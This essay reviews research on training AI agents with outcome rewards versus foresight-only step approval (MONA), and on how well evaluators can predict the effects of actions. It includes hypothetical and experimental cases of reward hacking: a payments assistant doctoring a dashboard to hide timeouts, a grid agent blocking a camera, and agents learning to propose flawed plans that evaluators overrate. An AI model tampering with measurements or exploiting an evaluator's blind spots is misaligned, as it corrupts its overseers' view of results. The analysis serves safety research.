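$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted rewards, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The symbol $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that collected the data:

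$$C_{\mathsf{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{\Pr(\pi \text{ takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h)}{\Pr(\pi_{\text{off}} \text{ takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h)}.$$

Earlier analyses instead compared the probabilities of whole runs, and the ratio between them can be very large. Suppose a task has 20 choices between left and right, and the data come from a policy that chose at random. A policy that always goes left produces the all-left run about a million ($2^{20}$) times as often as it appears in the data. But if the states don't record earlier choices, each left turn is only twice as common as in the data. Under the theorem, the amount of data the learner needs depends on the factor of 2 rather than the factor of a million. Since process supervision needs the same kind of coverage, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to polynomial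 factors in the horizon $H$.

The result requires the true reward function to be among the candidates and the data to cover every policy that training might produce, although a more cautious algorithm needs the data to cover only the best one. A polynomial difference can also be large. For a fixed error, the bound lets the number of runs grow with $H^3$, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many runs.

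If each token a language model writes is an action, the state is all the text so far, so the final state contains the entire run. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures of coverage are then essentially the same. The result still doesn't favour process supervision, but its guarantee becomes very weak.

For tampering, the more important assumption is that $R$ is the true total, which is false when $R$ is read from a doctored dashboard. The theorem also assumes that the process-supervised learner sees the true value of each step rather than a forecast of it. The theorem therefore bounds what a learner loses by seeing results only in total, but doesn't address what it loses when its evaluator never sees them.

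### Step labels computed from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate them. The best-known method, Math-Shepherd, appeared in 2023. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains how it works. Take a solution that is complete up to some step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. With $N$ attempts, the label for step $t$ is in effect

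$$c_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{attempt } j \text{ ends in the correct answer}\right].$$

If six of eight attempts succeed after step 3 but only one of eight succeeds after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The label measures how often attempts succeed after a step, not whether the step is valid. A correct step on a difficult route can get a low label, and a mistake that the model usually repairs can get a high one.

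This is called process supervision because the labels belong to steps, but all of the information in them comes from final answers. Jia and colleagues make the connection exact. They show that a learner can recover the best policy for the original outcome reward by training on each step's *advantage*, which is how much the step changes a reference model's expected result. For any reference policy $\mu$,

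$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, raising the total advantage is the same as raising the expected outcome.

They also prove that using the success rates as rewards, without taking differences, can lead to the wrong policy. In a small example, a reference model opens a problem with X or Y equally often. After Y, it succeeds 80% of the time whatever it does next. After X, it picks at random between a finish that always works and one that never does, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Its overall success rate is 65%.

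| Plan | Sum of success rates | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X, then the finish that works** | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 1 |
| **Y, then any finish** | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.8 |

Adding up success rates favours Y, and adding up advantages correctly favours X.

So labels of this kind can be outcome supervision applied to each step, with the same incentive to tamper. If the payments company labelled each edit by how the finished releases looked on the dashboard, the line that hides timeouts would get an excellent label.

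Many of Math-Shepherd's successors also depend on final answers. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (MiPS, 2024) trains a judge to predict the percentages directly. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to produce such labels in bulk. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers to estimate a partial solution's chance of success, then looks for the first step where that estimate drops sharply. *STRIDE* (2026) trains a verifier to turn the final outcome into written feedback on every step.

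*LeanPRM* and *ScalePRM* (2025) are exceptions. *LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a judge that reads ordinary mathematical prose. *ScalePRM* uses no answer key. A model checks a solution step by step, that check is critiqued for errors, and a further prompt merges the check and the critique into a better check.

| Method | Source of the step labels | Could the label use the known final answer? |
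|---|---|---|
| **Human labels in Uesato and colleagues** | People asked to find the first major mistake | Yes, they saw the reference solution |
| **Math-Shepherd, MiPS** | Share of attempts that end correctly | Yes, the label is computed from it |
| **OmegaPRM** | The same, with a tree search | Yes, the label is computed from it |
| ***AutoPSV*** | Drops in a verifier's confidence | Yes, through the verifier's training |
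| ***STRIDE*** | A verifier's comments on each step | Yes, through the verifier's training |
| ***LeanPRM*** | Formal checks of the steps | No, it checks the logic |
| ***ScalePRM*** | Repeated checking by models | No |

Once trained, any of these judges can rate a new step before seeing its result. Their success is good evidence that an evaluator can apply lessons from past results to new actions. But tamper-resistant feedback is meant for situations where the evaluator has no reliable results to learn from, and the judges' success is poor evidence about how an evaluator would do there.

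Even the two exceptions don't settle much. A step in a proof is valid or invalid regardless of what happens later, but whether a retry rule charges customers twice depends on an old refund routine elsewhere in the software. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between mathematics and the work of agents, noting that the correctness of a single agent action isn't clear-cut, so researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

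### Rating clicks that nobody makes

At least one group has trained agents without doing that. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, trained agents that use websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Their method alternates between two stages:

1. The agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, in at most 20 steps each, and the system records every screen it reaches.
2. For each recorded screen, the agent proposes several new actions. A judge marks each one correct or incorrect, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Nobody carries out these actions.

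The judge is a general-purpose model that can read images, and its ratings are foresight ratings in the strict sense. It sees the task, the history of actions and the screen *before* the proposed action, with a mark showing where the agent wants to click. It is instructed to predict what the action would do (a "mental rollout") and then decide whether that would advance the task.

The design also closely resembles decoupled approval. The agent acts on one sample from its policy and learns from ratings of other samples, and no action gets credit for later ratings. He, Yang and their co-authors chose this design to save money, because live websites are slow and trying out every candidate would have multiplied the cost. They weren't trying to prevent tampering, and they didn't test whether their agents tampered with anything.

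They compared the method with two others. One imitates the agent's own successful runs. The other, rule-based step training, also starts from successful runs, but rewards a proposed action if it matches what the agent did there, with the same type of action, similar text and a click on the same part of the screen. These are the success rates for the smaller agent, which has 4 billion parameters:

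| Training method | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No further training** | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| **Imitating successful runs** | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| **Rule-based step training** | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| **Foresight ratings (PRO-CUA)** | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

Foresight ratings did clearly better on two of the three benchmarks and about a point worse on the third. An 8-billion-parameter agent did best with foresight ratings on all three, scoring 43.2% on WebVoyager against 33.8% with rule-based training. WebVoyager is the benchmark most similar to the training tasks, which probably explains part of the large gain there.

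Only a small part of that gain seems to come from better judgement of individual actions. In a separate test on WebVoyager, He and colleagues gave every method the same screens, all from successful runs. Rule-based training again reached 34.7%, and training on the judge's ratings reached 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge model. The judge's advantage was about 2 points on equal data, compared with 7.7 in the full experiment. The rest presumably comes from failed runs. The rules can't use these runs because there is no correct action to copy, but a foresight judge can still identify what the agent should have done, even on a screen it reached by mistake.

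The judge didn't have to be especially capable either. The 36.6% came from a judge of the same size and model family as the agent, and the 36.8% from the stronger GPT-5-mini. The small judge was much more lenient. It approved more than 70% of actions, while GPT-5-mini approved about half. This mattered little because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each action only with the others proposed for the same screen:

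$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of action $i$ and $G$ is the number of proposals. A judge that is too generous to everything does little damage. A judge that consistently prefers the wrong action still teaches the wrong lesson.

This is the best practical evidence so far that foresight ratings can train a useful agent, but it doesn't measure what the agent loses by being trained on them. Measuring that would require a comparison with an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on whether whole tasks succeeded. He and colleagues left this out, arguing that such training is slow, needs a lot of memory and gives too little information about each step. Both of the methods they did compare use outcomes only to choose which runs to copy. Actions are also easier to rate in advance on web tasks. Most clicks do what they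 appear to do, which is less true of a program nobody has run, and a task of 20 steps leaves little time for a hidden side effect to appear.

### Judges that see the next screen

Other work from 2026 gives the judge more to look at. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, built a judge that reads the screens before and after every action. One part of the system writes down what changed at each step, and another notes what the agent clicked on. A third reads the resulting timeline, asks for details from particular screenshots, and scores both the run and its steps. The reward for run $i$ is

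$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}},$$

the score for the whole run plus twice the average score of its $N_i$ steps. Every step in the run shares the credit, so this is mainly outcome supervision, with hindsight ratings of the steps mixed in.

Wan and colleagues made a comparison that is missing from *PRO-CUA*. They trained two agents on desktop tasks in three areas, using either their judge or the benchmark's own rules for deciding whether a task had succeeded. On new tasks, the judge-trained agents succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. On the training tasks, the rule-trained agents did better. One of them succeeded 56.2% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the same agent trained with the judge. The benchmark's rules measured success in every case, so the agents trained on those rules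 had learned to satisfy them on familiar tasks in ways that carried over less well to new ones.

The judge missed most mistakes even when it could see the next screen. In runs where people had labelled 5,634 executed steps, it caught 33.1% of the faulty ones, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were faulty. Some errors evidently don't show up on the next screen, or show up in a way the judge can't interpret.

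Comparing the two projects can't show how much the extra screen helps, because they used different agents, tasks and algorithms, and one judge rates single actions while the other mostly rates whole runs. No study from 2026 appears to have trained the same agent twice with the same judge, once with the next screen visible to the judge and once with it hidden. The pipeline in *PRO-CUA* could be adapted for this by carrying out each proposed click in a copy of the browser and showing the judge the page that opens. One of MONA's authors has suggested that evaluators could safely see that much. The experiment would require the browser time that the method was designed to save.

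## How much an evaluator can know before an action is carried out

Without an experiment that trains the same agent with and without visible results, the best way to estimate what foresight ratings give up is to look at how well evaluators can predict results. A more careful payments manager would have found the double charges by reading the company's code, which contained both the new retry rule and the old refund routine. But more care would not have helped the manager predict the recovered sales, because nothing in the code showed that a large bank rejects first attempts at busy hours.

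### A ceiling on prediction

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, turn the second kind of ignorance into a theorem. They study AI agents that write machine-learning programs. Running one program can take hours, so the agent would like to choose between candidates without running them. Let $X$ stand for everything available at that point: the task description, a report on the data and the candidate programs. Let

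$$\eta_k(X) = \Pr[\text{candidate } k \text{ would win} \mid X].$$

A selector is any procedure that picks a candidate without running one. If it picks candidate $k$ with probability $\pi_k(X)$, its accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \pi_k(X)\,\eta_k(X)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \eta_k(X)\Big].$$

The left side is a weighted average because, given $X$, the pick is independent of how the programs would really perform. The inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

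Suppose a selector must choose between programs A and B, and A wins in 70% of the pairs that look exactly like this one. A selector that always picks A is right 70% of the time. One that picks A only 80% of the time is right $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of the time. More reasoning can raise its accuracy to 70% by getting it to pick A every time, but no higher.

This fixed-information ceiling applies to models of any size, including those that simulate the programs in detail, because a simulation is also computed from $X$. Only new evidence can raise it. Training a candidate on a small part of the data would provide such evidence, but Lee and colleagues classify that as a form of execution. An explanation from the payment assistant could also raise the manager's ceiling if it supplied true facts that the manager didn't have.

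The theorem puts a ceiling on foresight but doesn't show that foresight is poor. For a step in a mathematical proof, the ceiling is 100% because everything that matters is on the page. The ceiling is what a perfect reasoner who knows the exact odds could reach, and real evaluators do worse. Lee and colleagues accept that more thought can bring an evaluator closer to it. Measurement is needed to find out how high the ceiling is for a given kind of work and how far below it evaluators fall.

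They also warn against one way of thinking harder. If an evaluator predicts an action's value by simulating $H$ stages of what follows, and the simulated odds at each stage are off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$, the error in the predicted value can reach

$$\min\{1,\, H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\} + \varepsilon_{\text{eval}},$$

where values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the error in judging the final state. A month simulated day by day, with an error of 1% per day, could put the value off by 0.3. This is a worst case, but it gives a reason to learn directly which proposals turn out well instead of trying to picture everything that will happen.

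### Ten rounds with an untested option

How much reward an agent loses because of the limit on an evaluator's knowledge depends on what happens after the rating. Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of ten rounds and learns only from an evaluator's ratings. Option A always yields a reward of 5. Option B yields either 10 every time, with probability 0.4, or nothing every time.

An evaluator who judges each round by its expected payoff compares 5 for A with $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ for B. This evaluator recommends A in every round, for a total of 50. If the agent instead tries B once and then keeps whichever option works better, it earns 100 when B is good. When B is bad, it earns nothing in the first round and 45 in the other nine. The average is

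$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 45 = 67.$$

The evaluator can recommend the trial without hindsight, because a foresight rating can include everything an action is expected to lead to, including the knowledge gained from a trial. In the first round, B should be rated 67. A should be rated only 65, because the agent would earn 5 and then run the same trial with nine rounds left, which is worth 60. The evaluator rates B before anyone knows whether it works, and the rating stays at 67 even if B then yields nothing.

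The trial in the first round is worthwhile only if the evaluator learns the result. Otherwise, the evaluator still has to rate B at 4 and A at 5 in the second round.

| What the evaluator learns | Best plan | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing, in any round** | A every time | 50 |
| **Each round's result, after rating it** | Try B once, then keep what works | 67 |
| **Whether B works, before the first round** | B if it works, otherwise A | 70 |

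An evaluator with perfect foresight would score 20 points more in total than one who never sees results. An evaluator who can use results only to inform later ratings would gain 17 of those points. That evaluator would miss the other 3 because some things can be learned only after an action is carried out.

At the payment company, the assistant's request to record an extra field for a week was a trial of this kind. A manager who rates proposals only by their direct benefit will turn down such a request, while one who also values the information it would provide may approve it.

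The example favors trials, since one round settles the question and a failure loses few points. If a failed trial lost more than about 28 points, the evaluator would do better to stay with A. Real trials can also be inconclusive. For example, a week without complaints wouldn't prove that a retry rule never charges anyone twice. The evaluator also has to predict the 0.4.

### Picking the better program

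The largest tests of predicting results in advance come from machine learning, where researchers can run both options and see which wins. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 18,438 pairs of programs. They gave language models a report analysing the data and asked which program in each pair would score higher. Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 of these pairs, labelled with the real winner, and tested it on 12,438 others.

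| How the winner was picked | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning** | 52.8% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning** | 53.1% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 58.8% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 61.5% |
| **ForeCritic** | 79.4% |
| **ForeCritic, both programs new to it** | 71.5% |
| **Running both programs and comparing their validation scores** | 72.2% |

The rows cover overlapping but not identical sets of pairs. The general models scored between 53% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%, so they had only a modest ability to tell good programs from bad. The collection leaves out near-ties, so close calls don't explain their mistakes.

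Programs could appear in more than one pair, and ForeCritic may have done well partly because some of them were in its training data. The 71.5% comes from 501 pairs in which neither program was in that data. Those pairs seem harder in general, since the model ForeCritic started from also did worse on them. But all 26 tasks appeared in training, so even the 71.5% is for new programs on familiar tasks.

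Reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy only slightly, from 52.8% to 53.1%. Lee and colleagues connect this tiny gain with their ceiling, but the ceiling can't explain it, because ForeCritic was right far more often with the same kind of inputs. Qwen had plenty of room to improve, but it lacked experience of how such programs turn out.

The last row of the table shows that judgments made after seeing results can also be wrong. A validation score comes from running a program on data that the agent has set aside, but the programs are ultimately judged on a separate, hidden test. An agent that ran both programs and picked the one with the higher validation score would choose the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

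ForeCritic's confidence also helped indicate when it was right. On the 38% of pairs where its confidence was highest, it was right 95.2% of the time. An evaluator like this could approve the clear cases in advance and refer the rest for trials.

Lee and colleagues then replaced results with predictions inside working agents. AIDE, an agent that searches for good programs, normally runs every candidate. With ForeCritic choosing between candidates, it ran only its final program, apart from repairs. Its average score over ten tasks was 0.599, compared with 0.600 when it ran every candidate, and it took less than a quarter of the time. With a selector that was right on only 56% of pairs, the average fell to 0.499. Each average mixes different scoring systems and includes one run per task, so small differences mean little. Still, in this setting, good predictions replaced most results without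 a visible drop in score.

### Newer models and larger changes

The general models in that table date from 2025 or early 2026. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five newer ones on 269 ideas for improving or worsening a program. The models saw the task, the code, its current score and the exact edit, and had to predict the new score. In one case, the starting program had an error score of 0.432, and an AI model proposed averaging the program's predictions with those of a second program, which cut the error to 0.361.

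| Model | Direction correct | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 82% | 0.49 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 78% | 0.41 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 76% | 0.38 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 72% | 0.18 |
| **Kimi K3** | 69% | 0.13 |

These percentages aren't comparable with the pair results, because predicting whether one edit will help is a different task from choosing between two programs. The researchers also requested harmful ideas half the time, which may have made it easier to guess whether an edit would help.

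Bansal and colleagues use $R^2$ to calculate how much an evaluator loses by choosing ideas from predictions alone. If it picks the most promising of many ideas, and predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the pick achieves on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's advantage over an average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$, so relying on its predictions gives up 30% of the possible gain. Relying on Kimi K3's predictions gives up 64%.

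All five models underestimated large changes. When an edit improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This matters for discoveries like Move 37, since an evaluator may recognise an improvement but underestimate its size. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about identifying dog breeds.

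In this study, thinking longer helped the strongest models. Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while the scores of the two weakest models barely changed. We would expect this if the strong models had not reached their best possible performance and could use the extra time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a partial estimate of how much of the remaining error any evaluator could remove. It asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same project. It divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Using the project's last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608. To find out how much of this was chance, the study repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew each experiment's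 true average score would have had an error of at least 0.211.

Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by around October 2030. They may never close all of it, because a forecaster who has only a description of an experiment doesn't know its true average score. The best accuracy possible from the description alone lies somewhere between today's accuracy and the limit set by chance.

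### The value of earlier results

The ten-round example suggests that evaluators lose most when results never reach them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much it helps to have earlier results. They gathered 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours of processor time. They then had a model rank unseen experiments by how much each would improve performance. They scored its ranking by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

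In one set of experiments, on training a small language model, the forecaster scored 0.609 with little reasoning and no records of earlier experiments. Raising its reasoning effort to the maximum increased the score to 0.648, while giving it 320 records and little reasoning increased it to 0.892. Wang and colleagues tried 13 forecasting models on this task, and the weakest with records (0.638) scored higher than the strongest without them (0.621).

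Records raised the average correlation across five kinds of work from 0.506 to 0.774. Records from related projects helped less. When the forecaster had only the results of experiments on four other training set-ups, its average score rose from 0.628 to 0.729.

Results from other set-ups can also mislead. One set-up, Nanochat, already used an efficient training method called Muon. Variants of Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that averaged similar cases predicted a gain of 0.018, but the actual result was a loss of 0.036. The language model, without any records, predicted a loss of 0.035, apparently because it considered what Nanochat already used. A payments manager who had seen a retry rule succeed at another shop could make the same mistake if that shop had no old refund routine.

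Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence of what is lost when results are withheld. In their main experiments, an AI proposes experiments and sees a score after each one. For four tasks, they withheld the scores and the method of scoring. With scores, Claude Opus 5.0 had needed about 11% less computing time than the best human experts to reach the same quality. Without them, its efficiency fell by about half. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the model partly made up for the missing scores by building its own tests.

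At least in machine learning, an evaluator who has seen many comparable results can predict new ones quite well, as long as the results they saw were genuine.

### Experts and research ideas

People have trouble with these predictions too, even in their own field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which had worked better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five language technology researchers judged 45 difficult pairs, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with access to older papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

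The difference between 48.9% and 64.4% is only seven pairs, so it is uncertain whether the people or the model predict better. The experts also spent just nine minutes on each judgment, much less than they should spend on an important approval. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained model was right 77% of the time, while untrained models did no better than guessing. As with ForeCritic, the predictions were useful only after training on past results.

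Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared ratings of the same ideas before and after researchers carried them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written either by an expert or by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished work from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had scored the ideas themselves in an earlier study.

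| | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Effectiveness, AI ideas** | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| **Effectiveness, human ideas** | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| **Overall, AI ideas** | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| **Overall, human ideas** | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas before execution. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher, although that lead isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Harsher reviewing in the second group can't fully explain the drop in effectiveness scores, because the human ideas' effectiveness scores held steady. An idea's scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated.

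This is close to the situation of an evaluator who must choose between proposals from an AI agent and from people. The foresight scores were biased towards the AI system, even though nobody had trained it to impress these reviewers. The system dates from 2024, and newer ones may propose sounder ideas, but they may also describe weak ideas more convincingly.

Some studies score judgments of research proposals by how often they match experts' judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so these figures measure only agreement with experts, a limitation that Jaffe and Sherburn also point out.

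Experts can agree with each other often and still be wrong often. In Wen and colleagues' study, individual experts agreed with the majority about 75% of the time, but the majority was right about half the time. The proposals in *TASTE* may be easier to judge, and the researchers discussed them in pairs before scoring them. But a model that matched the experts perfectly would repeat any mistakes they share.

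### Forecasting world events

AI systems have improved quickly at general forecasting. In comparisons run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench.

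These results make AI models more attractive as evaluators, but they don't show how well anyone can predict the effects of a proposed action. Models could match the best human forecasters while both remain far from the highest achievable accuracy. Forecasters in these contests also answer questions about public events, whereas an evaluator has to judge a description written by an agent whose training depends on the evaluator's answer.

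The most cautious MONA evaluator approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. An evaluator who relies instead on a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, can approve plans they don't understand.

However, a better forecaster may be too good at predicting reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality. They would correctly forecast a high score, and the evaluator would approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

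### Unintended effects

Almost all of these studies are about how well an action will achieve its purpose. The payments manager also needs to predict side effects, such as double charges, and there is much less evidence about those. In a small, artificial test in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), a planner chooses between six actions in a system of connected variables. It uses a learned model to simulate each action three steps ahead, and rejects any that would push a particular variable past a safety threshold. The action never sets that variable directly, so any harm is a result of changes to other variables.

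Madapathi scores the planner 0 if it causes as few violations as one that knows the true system, and 1 if it causes as many as one that assumes actions change nothing. With the best learned model, the score was 0.25 in systems of 10 variables and 0.41 in systems of 20, so side effects were harder to foresee in the larger systems. But there were only two larger systems, and they were also much more densely connected, with around 60 links instead of about 10. Company software has far more parts than these systems, although a person or language model can read its code, which this planner couldn't do.

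### How much error MONA can absorb

An agent can learn from imperfect ratings as long as they put its options in roughly the right order. Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If every predicted value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the option with the highest prediction is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best option. If the best option is more than $2\varepsilon$ better than the next, the agent will pick it. As with He and colleagues' lenient judge, an error that affects every option equally doesn't change the agent's choice.

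Small losses can add up over a long task. Suppose the evaluator tries to forecast the total reward if an expert takes over after each action, and every forecast is within $\varepsilon$. At each step, the agent's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the expert's. By the identity that Jia and colleagues use for advantages, these differences sum to the overall difference between agent and expert, so

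$$J(\text{agent}) \;\ge\; J(\text{expert}) - 2\varepsilon T$$

for a task of $T$ steps. An error of 0.01 per rating could cost up to 0.4 over 20 steps and 4 over 200. The real loss is usually smaller, since the agent can also improve on the expert, but longer tasks need more accurate ratings to keep the same guarantee.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate foresight in the grid with the blocked camera by adding random noise of different strengths to the ideal approval. They also varied how far ahead the agent optimised. Instead of considering only the current step, it could add up the rewards of several steps and use the evaluator's approval to value whatever came after:

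$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right].$$

The larger $M$ is, the more of the agent's foresight comes from its own optimization and the less from the evaluator.

With ideal approval, agents blocked the camera only if they looked far enough ahead. As the approval became noisier, the myopic agent became less reliable, and an agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon was long enough for the agent to succeed and short enough to keep it from hacking.

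This is encouraging because it means an evaluator's mistakes don't immediately force a choice between a useless agent and a dishonest one. But Farquhar and colleagues could find the safe horizon only because they knew what the hack looked like and could count how often it happened. A company that can't recognise the hack wouldn't know when to stop extending the horizon.

MONA also worked with imperfect ratings in the two language-model experiments. But in both, the agent received a reward based on the result of its final step, so training didn't depend on foresight alone.

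The noise in the grid was random, so it did not systematically raise the ratings of bad actions. But a manager who never thinks about the refund routine will overrate every retry rule that conflicts with it, and training will favour the rules that are overrated most.

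## When foresight-only approval rewards plausible but bad actions

If the payment assistant proposed retry rules at random, the manager's blind spot about refunds would let a bad rule through now and then, and most approvals would still be sound. Training can make bad actions that look good common if four conditions hold:

1. The defect doesn't show in the proposal.
2. The agent knows something relevant that the evaluator doesn't, or can come across the defective action by trial and error.
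3. Training searches hard enough to reach such actions.
4. No later result corrects the rating.

The double-charging rule meets the first condition because the old refund routine is elsewhere in the software. The second condition can hold even if the assistant is honest and has never come across the routine, because it will still learn to propose rules that conflict with the routine if those rules also seem likely to recover more sales. The fourth holds whenever the designers finalize a rating before anyone carries out the action.

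### How a search picks out the evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator can be right on average and still badly overrate the action that wins. Let $V$ be an action's true value, $E$ the evaluator's error, and $R = V + E$ the rating. Choosing the highest $R$ favours actions with a high $V$, but it also favours actions with a high $E$. If $V$ and $E$ are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$, the expected error behind a rating of $r$ is

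$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid R = r] = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; r.$$

Suppose the proposals' true values and the evaluator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 ratings will be about 3.5 on average, and half of that will be error. The evaluator is unbiased across the 100 proposals but overrates the top-rated one by about 1.8 on average.

The search still helps here, since the winner is worth about 1.8 more than an average proposal. The forecasts of machine-learning results mostly fit this pattern, where imperfect foresight loses part of the possible gain. A search does damage when a few actions have very high ratings but very low value.

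### One flawed plan in a hundred

Suppose a sound plan is worth 6 and the evaluator rates it 6. A flawed plan is worth −10 but the evaluator rates it 8, and each of the agent's proposals has a 1% chance of being flawed. The evaluator picks the plan it rates highest, so it picks a flawed one whenever the proposals include one. With $n$ proposals, the chance of that is $1 - 0.99^n$.

| Proposals searched | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average rating of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
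|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 6.02 | 5.84 |
| **10** | 10% | 6.19 | 4.47 |
| **100** | 63% | 7.27 | −4.14 |
| **1,000** | Almost 100% | 8.00 | −10.00 |

With 47 or more proposals, the company would do better on average to carry out no plan. But the ratings keep rising, so a company that watched only the ratings would conclude that searching harder was producing better plans.

Training has the same effect as a search. Many training methods penalise the agent, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum of the usual version, the agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. The flawed plan's 2-point lead multiplies its odds by $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the plan's share of the agent's choices rises from 1% to 7%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 36%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ to 97%.

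An agent that already knows which plans the evaluator overrates can propose a flawed one on the first try, without a long search. Knowledge and search are therefore substitutes, and limiting one gives little protection if the agent has plenty of the other.

Now let the evaluator wait for results, and suppose they expose the flaw nine times in ten. The flawed plan's expected hindsight rating is

$$0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times 8 = -8.2,$$

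so training favours the sound plan. Results wouldn't even have to be that revealing. The sound plan has the higher average as long as they expose the flaw more than one time in nine.

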